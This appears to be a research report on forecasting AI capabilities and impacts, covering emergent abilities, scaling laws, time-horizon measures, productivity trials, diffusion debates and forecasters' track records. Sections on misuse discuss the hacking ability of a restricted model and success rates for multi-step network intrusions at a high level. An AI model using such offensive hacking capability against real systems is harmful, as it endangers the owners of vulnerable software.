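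Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they asked many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance, so some of the earlier scores of zero came from tests too short to detect rare successes. They also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also produced a jump in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a harsh enough rule.

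The paper leaves open the possibility that some abilities really do appear suddenly. Its direct evidence also comes from fewer models than the original claim's did, because Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were private and outsiders could not run their own tests on them.

Later work found that some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on MMLU and a similar exam, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities. Both measures can show small improvements, yet neither improved much until the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

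Luck can produce a jump too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of a model to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A larger model can therefore seem to make a breakthrough because its seed happened to put it in the first group. A company that can afford only one training run at its largest size could not tell whether luck had caused the jump.

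### Why a regulator should still worry about jumps

A jump that comes entirely from all-or-nothing scoring may still be a real jump in risk, because the harm may be all-or-nothing too. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps and any failed step ends the attempt. A model that improves from 90% to 99% reliability per step goes from succeeding about one time in eight to about four times in five.

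Step-by-step testing can still give a regulator earlier warning. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, the formula shows that a fairly modest improvement would make it dangerous, while a test of the whole task would still show mostly failures. But testers have to know what the steps are, and real mistakes are rarely independent. An agent may notice an error and repair it, or misunderstand the goal and get ten steps wrong at once.

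The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 73% chance of at least one success. If failures do the attacker little harm and nobody notices them, the model becomes dangerous long before it is reliable. That point comes later if the first failure alerts the defenders.

### Predicting the score on a particular test

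An ability can be hard to predict even when it is scored on a smooth scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, this probability correlated strongly with training compute. The share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

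Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the correct one. A larger model might double the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% but raise that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%, and so miss a question that the smaller model got right. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong option. The Brier score, which had smoothed out jumps in the 2023 paper, did not solve this problem.

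Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often forecasts based on loss would work. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got steadily worse as the models improved at predicting text. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways.

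### Learning from models that already exist

Researchers can use public models instead of training their own series. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, while the second mainly reflected reasoning and the third programming.

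They then used those numbers to predict the score on a different, harder task. In most of their fits, the formula is:

expected score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability numbers, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to weaker models. Within one model family, the ability numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the same compute produces much more ability in some families than in others.

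In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Scores on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words, followed smooth curves, and the formula could forecast the rise from models that did barely better than guessing. It also predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. In May 2024 the team published its formulas in advance, and by September they had also worked for 20 newer models.

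This is strong evidence that many jumps look abrupt only because researchers had too few models to compare, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast what a model will be able to do before it exists. To predict GPT-4's agent scores, the team needed GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which were available only after the model had been trained. To make a forecast before training, they would also have to guess how efficiently the new model family turns compute into ability.

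In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer can reach with a given amount of compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each benchmark, they drew a boundary that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether it held for models from the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

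The main exception was mathematics. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on a set of hard maths problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Some of the gain in maths may come from longer training, because the comparison fixes the number of parameters but not the compute. Even so, a regulator who had judged models of that size by their early scores would have badly underestimated how good later ones would be at maths. The favourable results also provide little evidence about the frontier, because the main tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used.

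*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its scores so far. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. That average would satisfy most developers, but the error can still be large on the one task that matters to a regulator.

Forecasting methods have been tested least on hard tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Small models usually score close to zero on such tasks, so there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way around this, in which researchers give small models hints so that they start to succeed, measure how accuracy changes with both compute and the amount of help, and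 then calculate what a larger model would score without hints.

### When the method changes

All these forecasts assume that developers will keep using compute in roughly the same way, but reasoning models changed how they use it. In the Chinchilla formula, compute is used for more parameters (N) and more training text (D). Developers of reasoning models also use it for reinforcement learning and for longer chains of thought before each answer, and neither N nor D includes that compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made each answer more expensive.

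A forecaster who extended the mid-2024 trend would have underestimated progress on three of Epoch AI's four measures and been about right on the fourth, WeirdML. Nobody could have used the Chinchilla formula to predict where progress would speed up.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for earlier breaks of this kind. The eight-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of them increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap.

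Most of the remaining gain seems to come from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. LSTMs, which process text one token at a time, were common in language models before 2017. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target for loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so the advantage grows with scale. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, it is a factor of 352. The better balance between model size and training data that Chinchilla introduced contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, if every doubling counts equally.

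On this account, methods improve through long periods of small refinements and an occasional large change. The average rate of progress over ten years is therefore little help in predicting whether the next large change will come in one year or in eight. Small experiments may not help either, because a method that greatly improves a full-scale model may improve a small one only slightly, or even make it worse.

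The measured rate of improvement also depends on which model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type appears to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecast that methods will "keep improving at the historical rate" can therefore be true relative to an old model but imply no gain over the current one.

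The exact shares are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the results to budgets about a million times larger than those where the fitted curves begin. The reconstructed total is 3,360-fold, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate, and the researchers did not test improvements in data. Their work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The work is better evidence against assuming a smooth trend than for any particular figure. If it is right, it also weakens the link between compute and ability that some legal rules rely on.

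### Gains after release

A model's abilities can grow after its developer has finished training it. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, a user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that this helped with maths problems only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Someone who tried it on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless. Once such a technique exists, its effect can be fairly predictable. Ruan and colleagues forecast the gains for stronger models from results on weaker ones, but nobody can do this for a technique that hasn't been invented.

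Further training can improve some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared models that had only been pretrained with the best versions anyone had made from models with similar compute. The pretrained models were already close to the best on tests of knowledge, but far behind on maths and following instructions. A low maths score at release is therefore weak evidence of what a model will be able to do a year later, especially if its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can continue the training.

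Software around the model matters too, as GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 from an adapted set-up showed.

Users may also find abilities that the developer never looked for, because a developer can test only for the abilities it thinks of, and the possible tasks are endless. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players worked out how to make it discuss any subject. They also found that language models could act as simple recommendation systems, and that larger models did this better, although nobody had designed them for it.

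### What outsiders cannot observe

Forecasters need tests on which models partly succeed. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and they thought new abilities were most likely to appear on these tasks. Saturated tests cause the opposite problem, because even a perfectly accurate forecast of a score near the maximum doesn't show what the model can do beyond the test.

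Outsiders also lack much of the data. The Chinchilla formula requires a model's size, amount of training data and loss, which companies often keep secret. Ruan and colleagues had no training-compute figure for GPT-4, which is one reason they worked from benchmark scores. When Zhang and colleagues extended their method to closed frontier models, they could use only those with known compute. A developer can gather much more evidence, because it can run its own series of small models, track the loss during training and test unfinished versions. The most informative evidence may stay inside the company even when it invites in independent experts, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

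Unreleased models make prediction harder because public scores cover only the models that companies have chosen to sell. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. A regulator who relies on public data can usually check a forecast only on release day, when millions of users also have the model.

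## Why do stronger abilities not tell regulators what the impacts will be?

A regulator who knew the next model's test scores a year in advance would still not know how the model would affect jobs, prices, crime or health. For decades people treated the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation, as a great milestone. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), "not much about the world changed" when chatbots passed the popular version.

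### From a test score to an effect

A model's total effect is roughly a sum over everything people use it for:

total effect = n₁p₁v₁ + n₂p₂v₂ + n₃p₃v₃ + …

The impact of each use depends on how many attempts people make, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and how much good or harm a success does. Failures have effects too. A benchmark score estimates the chance of success under test conditions. The number of attempts depends on price, how far people trust the model, and what employers and the law allow. The good or harm from a success depends partly on how everyone else responds. For example, a model that is good at guessing passwords does little damage if accounts also require a code from the owner's phone.

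A narrow system's impact usually comes from one use, because its purpose limits what people can do with it. When US regulators examined the first eye-screening software, for example, they could estimate how many patients it would screen and weigh missed cases against false alarms. A narrow product can still work badly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Anyone evaluating the tool knew to check how many cases it caught, and it turned out to miss two-thirds of them.

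Nobody knows all the uses of a general model on the day it is released, because users discover more of them afterwards. This happens even inside the companies that make the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used coding agents mainly for research and infrastructure code in January. By August they also relied on them heavily for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them. These changes would have been hard to predict from a programming score.

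### Naam's comparison with real work

Kwa and colleagues devised the time horizon partly because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. In November 2026 a dispute began over whether the time horizon had the same problem.

Naam compared two estimates of the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time. One converted a model's public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style time horizon. The other came from OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performed on their own staff's work. The horizon based on public scores was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

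Those comparisons used scores for matching models. Naam also estimated that the overall frontier had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

OpenAI published its data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table shows the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

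| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The agents improved less than the table suggests if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and more if researchers handed over harder tasks of the same length.

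Fitting METR's curve to the two rows, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, provides a rough check on Naam. The estimated 80% horizon is about 13 minutes for March and 16 minutes for October, so it hardly moved in seven months. The October estimate is close to Naam's figure. The 50% horizon, however, rose from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, doubling every five months. The 80% estimates are much less reliable because they lie far below the task lengths in the table. Still, the same records can suggest near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the success rate chosen.

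### Three replies to Naam

One of the three replies from critics that Naam lists is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to convert. But the index would have to be badly wrong to produce a 33-fold gap. The best scores have been rising by about 15 points a year, and the measure in METR's earlier chart doubled about every four months, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 5 points. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A critic could instead say that the index measures the wrong skills, but that would nearly concede Naam's argument.

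Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies with the overall frontier, but not the 33 and 41, which Naam calculated from scores for matching models. Some evidence supports a lead. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. But Anthropic hasn't published figures like OpenAI's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Outsiders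 can't work out a time horizon from this estimate.

The remaining reply is about impossible tasks, such as fixing a fault in a system the agent can't access. Researchers sometimes ask for these, and even a few can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. The table shows a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks and the average slope from METR's software tasks.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
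|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 5.8 hours | 4 minutes |

If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, the model never reaches 80% success at any length. Impossible tasks could therefore explain Naam's entire ratio at 80% success, but less than a factor of two at 50%. A large gap remains at 50%, where GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week on METR's new set, roughly 18 times the two and a quarter hours from OpenAI's data.

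Much of that remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI are measuring different people's time. METR times people who are new to the code, and they can take up to 18 times as long as staff. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their systems well, a task that takes METR's newcomers a week could take those researchers only a few hours.

Real work is also messier than a benchmark. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes 16 kinds of messiness that Kwa and colleagues looked at, including mistakes that can't be undone and success that is hard to measure. Messiness held AI back more than it did people, but AI improved about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones. That similar rate of improvement fits the OpenAI data fairly well. Naam's evidence is strong against treating a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand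 over to AI today, but weaker as evidence that progress in real work is slow.

### When AI help doesn't save time

An agent can finish a task without saving anyone time, because someone has to write the request, wait for the result and check it. In the six months to July, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI was speeding them up.

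METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

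METR considers its new results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks, nine of which take two hours each with or without AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

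METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than in the first trial, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made the selection bias worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. A regulator who wants a reliable trial of an AI tool may therefore have to run it before the tool becomes popular.

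Surveys are easier to run, but they are less reliable because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. But METR's first group of developers thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown.

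### Paid projects and the cost of checking

Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest the opposite. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the professionals did. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out only two months earlier.

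That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months. People judge the results, so progress isn't limited to tasks that a computer can mark. But AI won't necessarily do 41% of freelance work soon, because a client doesn't know in advance which projects the agent will get right and has to pay someone to check.

Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a job and an AI attempt costs $20. A client who tries AI first hires the freelancer only if the AI fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the client avoids an average of $15 in freelancer fees per job, which is less than the cost of the attempt, so trying AI first loses money even if checking the work is free. At 41.3%, the client avoids about $248, so trying AI first saves money if checking costs less than about $228. The same rise in ability could therefore greatly change a market where clients can judge the work at a glance, such as logo design, but have almost no effect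 on one where checking takes an expert a day.

Checking AI output is often more work than a benchmark suggests. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The usual reasons were poor code quality and ignoring a project's conventions. In mathematics, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. Many of the proofs came with formal versions that a computer can check, which makes mathematics one of the easier fields to review.

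### The case that diffusion sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed of AI's impact depends mostly on how fast people and organisations can change. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades.

A new method first has to become a useful product. Then people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to restructure around it, which is usually the slowest step. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned the building and the work so that each machine could have its own motor. Better motors would not have sped this up much. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, law and caution slow adoption further, for good reason.

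This argument holds even if AI keeps improving. Benchmark scores could rise every month while AI's effects arrived only as fast as organizations could train staff, sign contracts and finish building work, which would give regulators time to watch and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having tried AI from relying on it. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Stanford's 2026 AI index puts enterprise adoption at 88%, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, but a company can likewise count as an adopter long before AI changes how it works. The index also found that agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks.

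Narayanan later applied the argument to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Narayanan's main precedent is software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off. Narayanan expects the same in other fields, because AI can take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

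OpenAI's data supports this in part. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced in August, and researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at coming up with ideas.

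The electricity comparison is weakest where adopting AI requires no new buildings or equipment. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. AI companies are unusually keen to adopt AI, so other industries will probably move more slowly. But if AI research is the first field to change, models may improve faster while hospitals and law firms are still running trials.

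The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI would not have to wait for slow institutions. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a belief common among AI safety researchers that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. The disagreement is largely about whether AI could also take over the work that comes between a new capability and its impact. Narayanan thinks people should keep doing this work because it lets them stay in control, and he sees AI research that runs without people as the case where they could lose that control.

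### Harms that need only a few users

Slow diffusion gives much less protection against misuse. In the sum above, a productivity gain needs a large n, since millions of workers have to change what they do, while a serious attack needs only one success with a very large v. Hospitals have to buy a system, train staff and answer for its mistakes, but a criminal can start on release day and ignore most failures. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same models, for example to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and that society should strengthen defences instead of relying on models to refuse harmful requests. This approach works best where defenders move quickly.

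An ability that looks dangerous in a test may not help a real attacker. Models can do well on written questions about laboratory work without being able to give a beginner steady hands or practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference.

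The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. In a pooled estimate, the AI group was 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.6, which covers both a slight hindrance and a large advantage. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were already out of date when the results appeared.

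Computer hacking has no such physical barrier. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

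A general index of AI ability would have given regulators a mixed warning about Mythos. According to a discussion on Todd's blog, Mythos was roughly on trend on one version of the Epoch index, but on Anthropic's own version it seemed to make six months of progress in 2.2 months. One participant pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data and that one converted it to the public scale. Neither chart separately measures hacking ability, which is what mattered to the owners of vulnerable software.

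In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, argues that people overreacted to Mythos. He accepts that it is very good at coding but calls 50% success a low bar and notes that there are no results for 95% or 99%. That is a good objection to letting the model run a bank's systems unsupervised, but it matters much less for an attacker who can try again after a failure.

Because few organisations had access to Mythos, it is also hard to judge how dangerous it was. If few attacks followed, that could be because the model was less useful to attackers than Anthropic feared, because attackers couldn't get it, or because defenders had used it first. The restriction on that class of model lasted about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

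## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Regulators who want to act before harm appears have to rely on forecasts. Since 2021, researchers have used contests, surveys and panels to record predictions about AI and check them later. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, whereas the best-known predictions about self-driving cars were too optimistic.

### How to score a forecast

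Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters judge the same ten events, and seven of the ten happen:

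| Forecast for each event | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² | 0.27 |

The forecaster who says 95% is overconfident and does worse than somebody who always answers 50%.

Forecasters asked to predict a number, such as a test score, give a range of likely values. If they are calibrated, the result should exceed their 95th percentile only about once in twenty questions.

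A good general record is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about AI, because forecasts can be well calibrated overall but biased in one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

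### The 2021 contest on maths and exam scores

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes on each question. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

On MATH, a set of problems from maths contests, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. That was roughly the score they had predicted for 2025, a prediction Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Their forecasts had treated scores this high as very unlikely on both tests. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower in recognising images altered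 to fool the software.

The size of the miss on MATH depended on timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The record until then was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this might explain the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that faced no such limit. Its forecast was for 2026, but the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

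Forecasts for the second year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had registered for MATH, and at the 66th for MMLU. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated progress on MMLU again. Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than the forecast itself. It listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH but overlooked that larger models usually train on more data. Two questions are very few for judging any forecaster's calibration.

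### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together with specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other.

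By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
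| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, a forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gives 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. All four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so a forecaster who did not foresee that improvement was likely to get every question wrong.

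Across all the questions that organisers could score, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

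### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys.

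The answers also depended heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median date by which they could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job too. Since these two answers are 69 years apart, a difference of a few years between surveys can't mean much.

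In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because of doubts that models that could solve hard problems with known answers would also find new ideas.

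### Two recent panels

The AI Digest, a newsletter, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians of its 421 respondents with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
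| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record, though the respondents were not typical researchers. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

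Respondents were less accurate about risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' hacking risk during the year, 65% for the rating on autonomy and 30% for the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show a general weakness, and the outcomes depended on how one company judged its own products.

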